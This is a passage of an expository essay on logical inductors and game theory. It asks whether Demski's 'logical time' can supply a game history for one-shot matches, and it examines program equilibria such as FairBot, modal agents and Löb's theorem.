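Suppose half of the small matches had short time limits and half had long ones, and the opponents cooperated in 4,900 of the 5,000 short matches and 4,100 of the 5,000 long ones. A price of 0.90 for every match would fit the overall total, but a trader could make an average profit of 0.08 a share by buying cooperation in the short matches and selling it in the long ones. For a one-hour match, 0.82 would be a better estimate, unless some other feature divides the long matches into groups with different rates of cooperation.

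A sequence is pseudorandom, for a given inductor, when no such feature is left to find. To define this, give each sentence a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, where the weights add up to infinity. A weighting of zeros and ones just picks out an infinite subsequence. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency $p$ if

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\, t_i}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i} = p$$

for every weighting that an efficient program can specify, where $t_i$ is 1 if the ith sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The weights may depend continuously on the market's prices, so "the days on which cooperation looked cheap" counts as a possible selection.

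Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n then approaches p. The proof is similar to the one for theorems. If p is 0.10 and the price keeps dropping to 0.05, a trader can buy at 0.05 and hold no more than one unsettled share at a time. The trader's purchases are one of the selections covered by the definition, so the fraction that pay out approaches 0.10. A thousand purchases cost 50 dollars and pay out about 100. Provability induction is the special case in which every sentence is true and p is 1.

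The digits of π are the standard illustration. The original paper's abstract mentions a 10% probability that "the nth digit of π is a 7", but taken literally this is the wrong example, because a trader has time to compute that digit by day n.

The formal version in the body of the paper uses digit number Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of exponents of fixed height. In its usual form, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is too large for anyone to write out. The sentence about the fourth digit is still short, because the position can be written as Ack(4, 4) without calculating it. If no efficient method predicts these digits, and a tenth of them are 7s in every efficiently chosen selection, the price approaches 0.10. The price for any single digit will eventually move from 0.10 to 0 or 1, when the deductive process reaches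 that digit.

### Calibration, and why many cases may be worth only one

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the things they call 80% likely turn out to be true. Logical inductors have a version of this property. Suppose there are infinitely many days n on which the inductor assigns the nth sentence a probability of about 80%. If the proportion of these sentences that are true approaches a limit, that limit is about 80%.

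A forecaster whose 80% predictions come true too rarely can fake calibration by also assigning 80% to statements it is certain are true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result about bias, the difference between the average price and the proportion of true sentences. For any efficiently specified selection of sentences, if the bias converges, it converges to zero.

Both results depend on convergence, which may not happen. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence from clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. The sentences in each cluster are all true if a certain remote digit of π is even, and all false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't predict the digit should give each sentence a probability of 1/2. But each cluster contains at least 90% of all the sentences so far, so at the end of a cluster the running proportion of true sentences is either at least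 90% or at most 10%, and the reasoner looks badly calibrated even though its forecasts were as good as possible.

The same thing can happen with matches. If 9,000 of the 10,000 small matches involved copies of one program that differed only in their comments, those 9,000 results would be weak evidence about a program written by somebody else. A trader that treated the copies as independent cases could make a lot of money on them and then lose it on the next family of programs.

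If a fast program can find out how each case in a selection ended before the next one arrives, this feedback makes the inductor's bias on that selection go to zero, even if the proportion of true sentences never converges. The result about pseudorandom sequences has a similar extension, which requires the frequencies to converge only for selections that include a limited amount of weight before the earlier cases are resolved. Under this weaker condition, the price in the cluster example approaches 1/2, provided that the remote digits are hard to predict.

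### Forecasting its own beliefs

An inductor's prices are the output of a computation, so it can also assign probabilities to claims about them, such as "on day n, the price of the nth sentence will be between 0.60 and 0.70". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the inductor's day-n confidence in this claim approaches 1 if the price is inside the range by more than a small margin, and 0 if it is outside by more than that margin. The margin can shrink over time but must stay above zero, because the inductor's knowledge of its own prices has limited precision.

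A logical inductor can also forecast prices that it has not yet computed. Once it has learned the relevant pattern, its price for a sentence today is close to the average price it expects on a given later day. If it expected a price of 0.90 next week, its price today would already be about 0.90. It also roughly trusts its later prices. It assigns a sentence a probability of at least about 0.95, conditional on the sentence's later price being above 0.95, even if the current price is low.

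Sentences about their own later price are an exception. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its later price is below 0.50. Its probability given that the later price will be exactly 0.50 should be close to zero, because that condition makes the sentence false. Given only that the later price will be extremely close to 0.50, its probability is about 0.50. The theorem on self-trust therefore uses a slightly blurred threshold.

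### Forecasting a larger agent

A logical inductor forecasts the beliefs it will hold after far more computing, without first doing that computing. It can forecast another agent's moves in the same way.

In game n of a hypothetical series numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, an agent runs a logical inductor for 2<sup>n</sup> days and then either cooperates or defects. A second inductor has to forecast the move after running for only n days. It can't repeat the agent's calculation, but the theorems still apply because "the agent cooperates in game n" is easy to write down and running the agent would eventually settle it. If the agent always cooperates, the second inductor's price for cooperation approaches 1. If the agent cooperates in 90% of the games with no pattern that an efficient trader could use, the price approaches 0.90.

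However, the small inductor has very few completed games to learn from. Even if the result of game n were available on day 2<sup>n</sup>, the inductor would have only nine results by day 1,000 and 19 by day 1,000,000. In practice it would have even fewer, because running a logical inductor for 2<sup>n</sup> days takes far longer than 2<sup>n</sup> steps.

Most of the useful evidence must therefore come from problems that take less computation, such as the same game played by agents that think for n days, or for ten. Logical inductors can learn relationships between sequences as well as patterns within them. If a small version of the agent cooperates only when the large version does too, the price of the claim that the large one cooperates will eventually be at least about as high as the price of the same claim about the small one. The inductor doesn't need to know what either will do. Garrabrant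 and colleagues prove a similar result for any linear inequality between truth values, as long as an efficient program can write the inequalities down.

This even helps with programs that never reach a decision, such as two that simulate each other forever. Suppose an efficient program lists matches that never end, and a computable function sets a time limit for each, however long. The probability the inductor assigns on day n to the nth match finishing within its limit approaches zero as n grows, even if the inductor is not certain that the match will run forever.

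The weak point of all these forecasts is the step from small cases to a large one. Suppose an opponent's code makes it cooperate in every match of up to thirty minutes and defect in longer ones. A trader that bets on "always cooperates" and one that bets on "cooperates up to thirty minutes, then defects" can place the same orders on all the small matches and earn the same profits, so we can't use those profits to decide which to believe about the one-hour match. The price there depends on how much weight each trader has in the firm and on what other traders do. If longer matches follow, the inductor will learn from its mistake, but a player with only the one-hour match to play can't. The opponent's programmer may also have a reason to include the switch if they know that other players will judge the code by its small matches.

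### The market's record and the player's history

It may seem odd to say that a logical inductor lacks a history, because it runs day by day and its prices depend on earlier ones. Traders carry their winnings forward, so what happened on day 10 can affect the price on day 1,000. Garrabrant and colleagues even define a "belief history", the list of all prices up to a given day, and a "strategy history", the corresponding list of trading strategies.

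A belief history records betting and computation. Entry 40 of a game history contains the moves in round 40, whereas entry 40 of a belief history contains the prices on day 40. The deductive process may have settled a hundred matches that day, or none. The traders don't play in the matches they bet on, so a trader that gets rich by betting that A will defect has done nothing to A, and A cannot punish it.

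The matches appear in this record only as sentences, and their order may be unrelated to the order of play. An agent might play B in the morning and C in the afternoon, but if the deductive process lists theorems by length of proof and the match with C has the shorter proof, that match comes first. Matches that don't involve the agent may come between the two. If the deductive process also reports observations, the agent's own matches can enter the list as they happen, but the logical induction criterion gives them no special status.

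A case counts as evidence whether or not the agent took part in it. If a trader buys "B cooperates" at 0.90 and B cooperates, the trader gains 0.10, whoever B was playing. The agent's presence matters only if it helps to predict the result. For example, if B treats this agent worse than it treats others, a trader can exploit that pattern, just as it could exploit a tendency to defect in long matches, and the inductor will learn to predict it. The inductor can learn this from computed matches between B and copies of the agent, even if the agent itself has never played B.

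## What could count as the history of a game for a logical inductor?

By the end of its hour, a logical inductor may have evidence from thousands of small matches, even though it has played no earlier rounds in the usual sense. Abram Demski's *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018) proposed treating the small matches as earlier rounds. If that works, tit-for-tat and the rest of the theory of repeated games apply even to two programs that meet only once.

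### Logical time

Demski's first example is a chess player who considers moving a bishop, imagines losing within several moves, and leaves the bishop alone. The real game depends on how the imagined game ended, so Demski calls the real game logically later. In general, one computation is later than another in logical time if it depends on or takes account of the other's result. A reasoner's logical past is the set of computations whose results it can already draw on, including simpler versions of the game it is playing.

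Events can have a different order in logical time than they do by the clock. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver will give them a lift to town only if convinced that they will pay on arrival. Once in town, though, the traveller has nothing left to gain by paying. In Demski's version the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for research on facial expressions, who decides by reading the traveller's face. Ekman decides before the traveller chooses whether to pay, but in logical time a prediction that takes account of that choice comes after it. Ekman can predict the traveller because the traveller resembles other people, and Demski attributes the resemblance to a fact much earlier in logical time that governs how faces and behaviour are related.

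In this view, predicting someone means being later than them in logical time, so two players who try to predict each other compete to be later. In a Nash equilibrium, each would have to be later than the other, since each makes the best reply to the other's choice. Demski leaves open whether logical time can contain such loops or whether they are a flaw in the equilibrium concept. Being earlier can also be an advantage. In Chicken, if one driver has already decided to go straight, the later driver predicts this and swerves.

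Demski calls logical time an informal aid to intuition and asks readers not to take it too seriously. Demski is interested in a formal definition only as part of a theory of logical causality, which would explain what follows if a computation had a different result. Testing logical time against the exact definition of a game history therefore holds it to a higher standard than Demski set. But Demski also uses logical time to recommend particular strategies, and a player can't follow tit-for-tat without a list of moves.

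### Simpler versions of the same game

An agent that can't compute how its own decision problem will turn out compares it with similar problems that are small enough to examine. This makes the agent logically later than those problems. These smaller problems include the same game between the same players with less time to think. Demski concludes that all games are iterated games in logical time, so iterated strategies are appropriate. Agents who are aware of logical time could cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma by playing tit-for-tat.

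Repetition also has a drawback. By the folk theorem, players in an iterated game can end up defecting nearly all the time. Demski thinks this is hard to avoid because, as the computer scientist Yoav Shoham and colleagues argued, a player who learns from the others also teaches them. Tit-for-tat does both, since it copies the other player's last move and so gives that player a reason to cooperate. Nobody has a good account of what it would mean to pursue both aims at once. Researchers who study learning among several agents usually avoid the problem by using repeated play only to find equilibria of the one-round game. Demski finds this odd, though understandable given the difficulty.

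Demski argues that you can't learn the best iterated strategy by replaying the whole iterated game, because repeating a repeated game only makes it longer. A fresh start would require the other player to forget what happened. For the start to be fresh for you, you would have to forget it too, and then you would have learned nothing.

A commenter, JenniferRM, suggested a partial solution. A player could imagine many versions of both players with different initial hunches, let them play the iterated game, then adopt the hunch that did best and stick to it. Someone who plays tit-for-tat because it wins tournaments is doing roughly this. JenniferRM did not think the method was close to optimal. It also only selects a strategy, so a player who adopts tit-for-tat would still need to know the opponent's previous move to copy it.

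### Proof length and logical strength

The name "logical time" is slightly paradoxical, since logical truths don't happen at any particular time. Demski liked the paradox, and pointed out in the comments that proofs still come in an order. In Demski's toy model, a theorem prover goes through every theorem, for example from shortest proof to longest, and a fact's logical time is when the prover finds its proof.

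Suppose the shortest proof that program A cooperates has 10,000 characters. A predictor with stronger axioms might prove the same fact in 200. By proof length, the predictor comes first, even though it has correctly predicted a choice that A reaches much later. A's axioms are too weak for it to recognise that the prediction is correct, so A treats the prediction as fixed and beyond its influence. From outside, we can see that agents would do better by acting as if they controlled the prediction. The puzzle arises because a player can be later by having longer proofs or stronger axioms, and here A has the longer proof while the predictor has the stronger axioms.

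For a logical inductor, extra computing time has much the same effect as extra logical strength, because the inductor eventually learns to predict what stronger axioms would prove. But an early forecast of an agent that thinks for longer can always be wrong. Demski argues that this breaks the loop, because the later agent's actual decision adds a little information, however predictable the agent is. Stronger axioms also carry the risk that they are inconsistent.

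This orders a logical inductor's belief states by day, but it doesn't order games. Suppose A's deductive process settles a match between B and C on day 90, and B's settles it on day 70. We know when each player learned the result, but not when the match took place or whether it came before some other match. If neither of two matches depends on the other, logical time doesn't order them, but tit-for-tat requires one of them to be the last.

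### Expectations as a summary of the logical past

A year later, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (Demski, 2019) offered a version that relies less on order. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which chooses policies without first taking certain information into account.) In this version, an uncertain expectation is a statistical summary of how things went in similar situations in the logical past. How the agent reacts to its expectations is then an iterated strategy that depends on the overall statistics of that past. For example, an agent that cooperates whenever it expects cooperation would be playing a repeated-game strategy that condenses the whole record into one number.

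The proposal came out of the problem of equilibrium selection. Most explanations of how players reach an equilibrium involve repetition, either real or imagined by the players, as in fictitious play. Demski argues that players who learn about each other by imagining rounds have turned the game into an iterated one, and asks what would stop them from taking advantage of that.

The summary naturally describes a logical inductor's prices, which settle at 0.90 when 90% of a patternless sequence turns out true. But Demski was not confident that the analogy was good, and found it "a bit frustrating" that policies have to depend on summaries and can't refer to particular rounds. The analogy also seems to fit players who act on proofs, which was a point in its favour.

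The overall frequency of cooperation is 0.90 whether the defections came in the first thousand of ten thousand matches or in the last thousand. A logical inductor might forecast better than this frequency, because a trader could spot the trend and push the price up to 0.99 in the first case and down to 0.05 in the second. But the price still doesn't record past moves, so a player who sees only 0.05 can't tell whether the opponent defected last time or merely resembles programs that tend to defect.

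migueltorrescosta, commenting on the 2018 essay, had asked about a similar kind of player. Why not learn the one-round game through "iterated play without memory"? The player would update its estimate of how likely each move is, but would have no access to the earlier games when choosing. That would rule out tit-for-tat and every other strategy that depends on the history.

Demski replied by asking how anyone can learn without memory. One can draw the formal distinction, but the agent still depends on the earlier games through what it has learned, and this makes other strategic behaviour possible again. In Demski's example, a learning method could check whether going straight in Chicken causes the other player to learn to swerve and, if so, always go straight.

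The payoffs in the earlier table (6 each if both swerve, 7 for the player who goes straight and 2 for the other if only one swerves, nothing if both go straight) show how that would work. A player who expects the other to go straight with probability q earns 6 − 4q on average by swerving and 7 − 7q by going straight, so swerving is better once q exceeds 1/3. Suppose A remembers only how often B has gone straight, and B has swerved in all of the first hundred matches, so A goes straight. B now starts going straight every time. They crash 51 times before A's estimate of q passes 1/3 and A begins to swerve. B loses 102 in total over those matches, compared with swerving and getting 2 each time. After that, B gets 7 a match instead of 2 and makes up the loss within 21 matches, so B can profitably teach A to give way even though A never looks at a particular round.

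dranorter, another commenter, thought that Miguel's suggestion had something right about it. A player can deliberately stay in the logical past, for instance by calculating an opponent's exact behaviour but refusing to look at some aspects of it. Memory could be imperfect in a different way at every step, in which case there would be no well-defined games and sessions, only what dranorter called "a huge mess". That mess, dranorter added, looks more like logical time.

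### Four possible lists of moves

Neither of Demski's essays specifies a list of moves for tit-for-tat to use. There are at least four candidates, and one can check each against the five properties of an ordinary game history. This comparison is new and should not be attributed to Demski or the commenters.

| Candidate | Ordered? | Particular moves? | Shared by the players? | Same players and game? | Do later decisions depend on the present move? |
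|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier days of the same deliberation | Yes | No, only prices | Only if both run the same inductor on the same inputs | Yes | No |
| The same game with less thinking time | Yes, but with no fixed step | Yes, once computed | Only if both use the same steps | Nearly | Only in longer matches, which may never take place |
| A numbered sequence of games | Yes | Yes, once revealed | If both use the same numbering | If the sequence keeps them fixed | Yes, possibly after a long delay |
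| All cases the traders treat as similar | No | No | No | No | Very slightly |

### Earlier days of the same deliberation

In *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Lionel Levine (2026) suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program could rely on its price for "the opponent cooperates" until a proof arrives. Over four days, the prices might be 0.50, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.85, which form a list with an order and a last entry.

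But the opponent didn't move on any of these days, so tit-for-tat has no move to copy. The nearest substitute is to plan to cooperate if yesterday's price was above 0.50. Under that rule, the player plans to defect after a price of 0.30 and to cooperate after a price of 0.70. All four prices, though, are estimates of one move, which the opponent's code fixed from the start. The price changed because the player learned more about that move, not because the opponent switched from defecting to cooperating.

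If we count each day's plan as a move, only the final plan earns anything, and no round follows it in which the opponent could punish a defection.

### The same game with less thinking time

This is the candidate that Demski mentions explicitly, and it is the most promising for a single match. Write $A_T$ for A's move when both programs have $T$ seconds, and $B_T$ for B's. If A can afford to run B's side of a match half as long, tit-for-tat becomes

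$$A_T = B_{T/2}, \qquad B_T = A_{T/2},$$

with both programs cooperating when $T$ is less than one second. Following the rule upwards from the shortest matches, both cooperate at every time limit, including the full hour.

The difficulty is that the choice of one half is arbitrary. Time can be divided as finely as we like, so there is no match just before the one-hour match, and B could just as well look at matches two-thirds as long. The fraction makes no difference while both programs cooperate, but suppose A defects by mistake in the 900-second match. If both programs halve the time, B copies the mistake at 1,800 seconds and A copies it back at 3,600, so A defects in the one-hour match. If A halves the time and B takes two-thirds of it, A's move at 3,600 seconds depends on B's at 1,800, which depends on A's at 1,200, then on B's at 600, and so on. B's move at 3,600 seconds depends on A's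 at 2,400, which depends on B's at 1,200, then on A's at 800, and so on. Neither chain includes A's 900-second match, so both programs cooperate in the one-hour match. Whether a defection gets punished therefore depends on the fraction each program uses.

For actual logical inductors, the steps would have to be far larger than a half. Running a logical inductor takes so long that the longest match whose result is available to a player may be tiny compared with the match it is playing. The player will have prices for the matches in between, but those are again forecasts rather than actual moves.

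A larger step makes it easier to hide a change of behaviour, but even the halving rule allows it, because B can tell from the time limit whether it is in a practice match or the real one. Suppose B is the program from the previous section that switches to defection after thirty minutes. A sees cooperation in the thirty-minute match and cooperates for the full hour, so B gets 5 and A gets 0. A could punish this in a two-hour match, but if nobody is going to play one, B has no reason to cooperate.

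In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) found a way to stop programs from telling the difference. Players submit programs that can run each other's code, and all the programs receive the same endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below a small threshold ε, and treats the count as the number of rounds already played. If ε is 0.1 and the sequence starts 0.52, 0.31, 0.07, two rounds have been played. To reconstruct these rounds, the program runs all the programs on the sequence starting at 0.07, which gives the first round, and then on the sequence starting at 0.31, which gives the second.

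A simulated program receives a random sequence just as the real one does, and can't determine how many rounds come after its own. It is in the same position as a player in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round, so it has a reason to behave well even in a simulation. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs, so a game played once can have a history in the full sense.

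The shared sequence supplies the order. If each program draws its own numbers, one may act as though two rounds have passed while the other acts as though five have. Cooper and colleagues find that, in general, the game then has no simple relationship to a repeated game. They find an exception for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's move. The usual Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't qualify, because a player's payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection add up to 4 (3 + 1), while the payoffs for the other two outcomes add up to 5 (0 + 5). The logical induction criterion doesn't give players a shared sequence or tell them how to number their simulations, so the agents' designer would have to add both.

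### A numbered sequence of games

Suppose instead that the same two agents play game 1 on day 1, game 2 on day 2, and so on. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* studies what such players end up doing in a setting like this. Tit-for-tat is now easy to write, since an agent can play in game n what its opponent played in game n − 1.

The numbering of days can matter a good deal. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* describes two inductors playing Chicken. One has a rich trader that makes swerving look bad on even-numbered days, and the other has a similar trader for odd-numbered days. Each inductor learns to swerve on the days when its opponent is likely to go straight. The author had no proof but thought this habit would probably continue after the traders ran out of money, because an inductor that experimented with going straight on the wrong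 day would crash. With the payoffs used above, taking turns earns each inductor an average of (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5. If one inductor's numbering were off by one and the habits stayed the same, both would go straight on half the days and both would swerve on the rest, so the average would fall to (0 + 6)/2 = 3.

Players also need to learn the result of the last game. If they observe each other's moves, the deductive process can output those moves at once. If they have to compute the moves, the result of game n might arrive only on day 2<sup>n</sup>. Until then, a player has only a probability for the opponent's last move, and that probability won't reflect a defection that nobody could predict.

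Such delays weaken punishment quickly. Suppose a defection comes to light d games later and both players follow grim trigger. A defector gets 5 in each of those d games and 1 from then on, so cooperation holds only if

$$3 \ge 5(1-\delta^d) + \delta^d, \quad\text{so}\quad \delta^d \ge \frac{1}{2}.$$

With d = 1, this is the familiar threshold of 1/2. With a delay of ten games, δ must be at least 0.933. If the result of game 10 arrives on day 1,024, the delay is 1,014 games and δ must be above 0.9993. The delay keeps growing, so however patient the players are, after some game the threat is too remote to deter anyone.

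When observations arrive promptly, the numbered sequence has everything a history needs because it is an ordinary repeated game, which can be defined without logical induction. The two programs in the one-hour match have no such sequence. We could make one up by varying the time limit, the opponent or the payoffs, but each choice would give a different game n − 1.

### All the cases the traders treat as similar

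The last candidate comes closest to how a logical inductor forms its beliefs, and to Demski's statistical summaries. None of the cases is the most recent one, so tit-for-tat has no last move to copy. The closest it can get is to match the overall rate, cooperating with probability 0.90 if the price of the opponent's cooperation is 0.90.

This gives the opponent very little reason to cooperate. Suppose the price is the frequency of cooperation in 10,000 past matches, currently 0.90. Against a player who cooperates with probability 0.90, defecting earns an average of 4.6 and cooperating earns 2.7, so a single defection gains 1.9. The defection lowers the frequency by about 1/10,000. If the opponent cooperates from then on, this lowers its expected payoff in the next match by about 0.0003, and the loss per match shrinks as the record grows. Without discounting, it would take roughly 8,800 more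 matches for these losses to cancel the gain.

An inductor can give one case more weight than this. If this opponent's defections have usually been followed by more, a trader will have learned the pattern, and one defection could bring the price down sharply. But the price moves only because the defection helps to predict later ones. If the opponent can make a defection look like a one-off, the price will hardly change and the opponent will go unpunished.

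Philippe Jehiel's *Analogy based expectation equilibrium and related concepts* (2026) describes a family of economic models in which each player sorts contingencies into analogy classes and forms a single expectation about average behaviour in each class. A contingency specifies whose behaviour is in question, what private information the players have, and the history of past actions, which everyone can observe. So these models start with histories, which the players then group. Logical inductors also have groups, but there is no agreed list of histories underlying those groups.

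### Would the players agree on an order?

In dranorter's account of the Hitchhiker, which was part of the original appeal of the term "logical time", Ekman has already caught the traveller lying about being willing to pay. Repeating the promise won't help unless the traveller can show that something has changed since the lie. In an imagined earlier round, a traveller got the lift and didn't pay. Ekman learned from this, and in the next round a traveller who hadn't expected Ekman to learn died in the desert. The present traveller has to convince Ekman that they come logically after both rounds, have learned from them, and won't change their mind during the drive.

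None of these rounds happened. dranorter points out that the problem might be easy if both people had the same concept of logical time and knew it. The traveller could then mention some trivial detail or agreed signal, much as people do to prove they remember a real event. But agents may lack the ability or incentive to use a shared imaginary version of their game, and dranorter asks when they would have a reason to adopt compatible notions of logical time. Demski did not reply to that comment.

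Demski's 2019 essay raises a similar worry about players who try to coordinate from behind a veil of ignorance, setting aside what they know and choosing as if from a common starting point. Players who stay behind their own veils can't tell which veil the others have chosen. People often manage to coordinate anyway because they have all learned from roughly the same world for a long time. Two programs may have less in common if each has run ten thousand matches that it chose itself.

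The incentives seem to be mixed. In Chicken, both drivers do better with a common order that lets them take turns than with two orders that clash. But each would prefer an imagined past in which it kept going straight until the other learned to swerve, because that past earns it 7 a match and the other driver 2. The Prisoner's Dilemma has a milder form of the same problem. Both players would accept a past full of cooperation, which gives them 3 each, but the column player would rather have one in which it defects every other time without being punished, for an average of 4. Because the rounds are imagined, each player can put forward the past that suits it, whereas after twenty real rounds neither could pretend to be in a different equilibrium.

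## Can players reciprocate without remembering earlier rounds?

Players who only imagine their earlier rounds can disagree about what happened in them. In a few games they can't disagree, because logic or the rules fix a single list of earlier moves. The players can still reciprocate, even though they meet only once and remember nothing.

### Programs that read each other's code

Suppose each player submits a program to play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the programs receive each other's source code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a pair of programs as a program equilibrium if neither player gains by submitting a different one. Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that the moves these programs make don't have to be a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

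CliqueBot, for example, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 3 each, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1. Cooper and colleagues note that Tennenholtz used programs of this kind to prove a folk theorem, so a game with a single round can have as wide a range of equilibrium payoffs as a repeated one. But adding a comment to one CliqueBot's code makes the two programs defect against each other.

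A less fragile program might simulate its opponent and copy the result, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead. Its program FairBot cooperates if the axioms of Peano arithmetic prove that the opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a defector. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses FairBot as its example of a program equilibrium. Two FairBots cooperate, as we will see, and get 3 each. Neither player gains by switching programs, because a program that defects against FairBot gets 1 and one that cooperates gets at most 3.

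FairBot cooperates with itself, although mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. The proof uses Löb's theorem, from 1955, which states that if the axioms prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then they also prove φ. Let φ be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If φ is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes φ true. The axioms prove this from FairBot's code, so they also prove φ, and both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev. It also holds for FairBots written in different programming languages, and for some that use incompatible axioms, as long as the two sets of axioms have enough in common.

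FairBot is a modal agent, a player whose move depends on what can be proved about how the other player moves against it or against simpler modal agents. CliqueBot isn't one, because it can respond differently to two programs that always behave alike.

### Computing a match level by level

Löb's theorem gives the result of the match but doesn't show much about how two players could reason their way to it. A second method uses Kripke frames, diagrams of possible situations that logicians use to interpret words like "provable" and "possible". For modal agents, a row of levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on is enough. At each level, "provable" means "true at every earlier level".

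Level 0 has no earlier levels, so every statement counts as provable there, including false ones. This level represents the hypothetical case in which the axioms contradict each other and therefore prove everything. Each program's rule then determines its move at every level.

The table below also includes DefectBot, which always defects, and ContrarianBot, which defects if it can prove that the other player cooperates, and cooperates otherwise. C stands for cooperation and D for defection, and the first program's move is listed first.

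| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Later levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot and FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot and DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| ContrarianBot and its twin | D, D | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot and ContrarianBot | C, D | D, D | D, C | D, C |

In the first match, each FairBot cooperates at level 0 because everything is provable there. At every later level, each cooperates again because the other has cooperated at all earlier levels. DefectBot defects at level 0, so FairBot defects against it from level 1 on. Two ContrarianBots both defect at level 0 because each can "prove" there that the other cooperates. From level 1 on, neither can prove this because the other defected at level 0, so both cooperate.

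The programs' real moves are the ones they settle on. In *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, Alex Mennen proves that modal agents always settle on a move. A statement of the form "this is provable" can change from true to false as the levels go up, but never back. A modal agent's rule combines a finite number of these statements, so its move can change only finitely many times.

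### FairBot as grim trigger

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski treats the levels as rounds. "Provable" then means "has held up so far", and FairBot becomes grim trigger, because one defection by the other player permanently ends its cooperation. Demski offers this as an intuition about modal agents, not a proof.

In its match with ContrarianBot, FairBot never returns to cooperation after ContrarianBot defects at levels 0 and 1, even though ContrarianBot cooperates at every later level. The real result is therefore that FairBot defects against a cooperator and gets 5.

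Tit-for-tat would have returned to cooperation at level 3, but it is not a modal agent. Against an opponent that alternated forever, it would alternate too and never settle. A modal agent can respond to the previous level only up to some fixed level, after which it must stop adjusting. Mennen uses a program like this in matching pennies, where one player wins if the moves match and the other wins if they differ. At each level, the program plays whatever would have beaten its opponent's move at the previous level. Against any finite set of modal agents, it can continue until all of them have settled, then keep playing the winning move. Any choice of modal agent, even a random one, therefore has a reply that wins almost every time, so the game of choosing modal agents has no Nash equilibrium.

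The list of levels has everything a game history needs. The levels have an order, they contain particular moves by the same two players in the same game, both players' moves at one level depend on the same earlier levels, and later moves respond to earlier ones. Unlike players in an ordinary repeated game, the programs receive no payoff until they settle. A defection at level 5 gains nothing by itself, so the calculation that required δ to be at least 1/2 does not apply here. In this respect modal agents resemble players with unlimited patience.

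Players can also use early moves as signals. Mennen considers a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10, the cooperator gets 0, and mutual cooperation gives each player 2. Both players would do better by tossing a coin to decide who exploits whom, for an average of 5 each. One player can randomly choose a modal agent whose moves at the first few levels encode the result, and the other player's program can read the code and play its part. Players can thus achieve any pattern of joint play that a referee could arrange, without having a referee. Making such an arrangement an equilibrium is harder, because a player might submit a program that exploits every version the other might send. Mennen finds an equilibrium that gives each player 5, but it requires the players to choose among modal agents of unlimited complexity.

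### Levels are not thinking time

Level 3 does not represent what a program has worked out after three steps, and the levels are not the shorter versions of the one-hour match. Barasz and colleagues describe a practical FairBot that searches only through proofs of up to N characters. If N is very small, no proof of cooperation fits, so two of these programs defect against each other. If N is large enough, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length guarantees that they cooperate.

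If matches are listed by thinking time, the same pair defects in all the shortest ones and cooperates in the long ones. A grim trigger player who went through that list in order would defect forever. If the matches are listed by level instead, the pair never defects, so there is nothing to trigger that response.

A logical inductor's list of proved statements has the same difficulty. On day 1 it contains little or nothing, and "the opponent cooperates" is added when a proof is found. At level 0, by contrast, everything is provable, and statements are dropped as counterexamples appear. The starting point matters a great deal. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024) describes a program called RaifBot that defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect. At level 0 it can prove anything, including that its opponent defects, so two RaifBots defect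 at level 0 and at every later level. This happens even though RaifBot sounds more generous than FairBot, since it gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt.

StrivingForLegibility uses these programs to explain how source code differs from ordinary information. In most games, the players choose without knowing each other's choices, or one player moves after seeing the other's move. Two programs that can read each other's code can each try to make their choice depend on the other's, which StrivingForLegibility calls a strategic time loop. Some loops are stable, such as two FairBots each cooperating because the other does. Others are unstable because no pair of moves fits both programs' rules if each predicts the other correctly. Programs that search for proofs can handle an unstable loop because the search finds no proof, as when ContrarianBot plays its twin.

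A loop can also have several stable results. Cooperation and defection are both consistent for two FairBots and for two RaifBots, and starting the levels from "everything is provable" selects one of them. StrivingForLegibility expects a strong correspondence between program equilibria in which players respond only to predicted moves and equilibria of repeated games. If that is right, the equilibrium selection problem from the folk theorem carries over, and the programmer has to decide which stable result the program should look for.

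### Matches against other players

FairBot's main weakness is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could defect and get 5. This is hard to fix because FairBot cooperates at every level against a program that does the same, so its moves there are identical to CooperateBot's. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent that considers only its own match and provably cooperates with FairBot must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

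Their solution, PrudentBot, cooperates if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. For the second proof it may assume that the axioms are consistent, which means ignoring level 0. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, so it would fail the test without this assumption. Under the assumption, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot at every level. Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot cooperates at levels 0 and 1, then defects from level 2 on.

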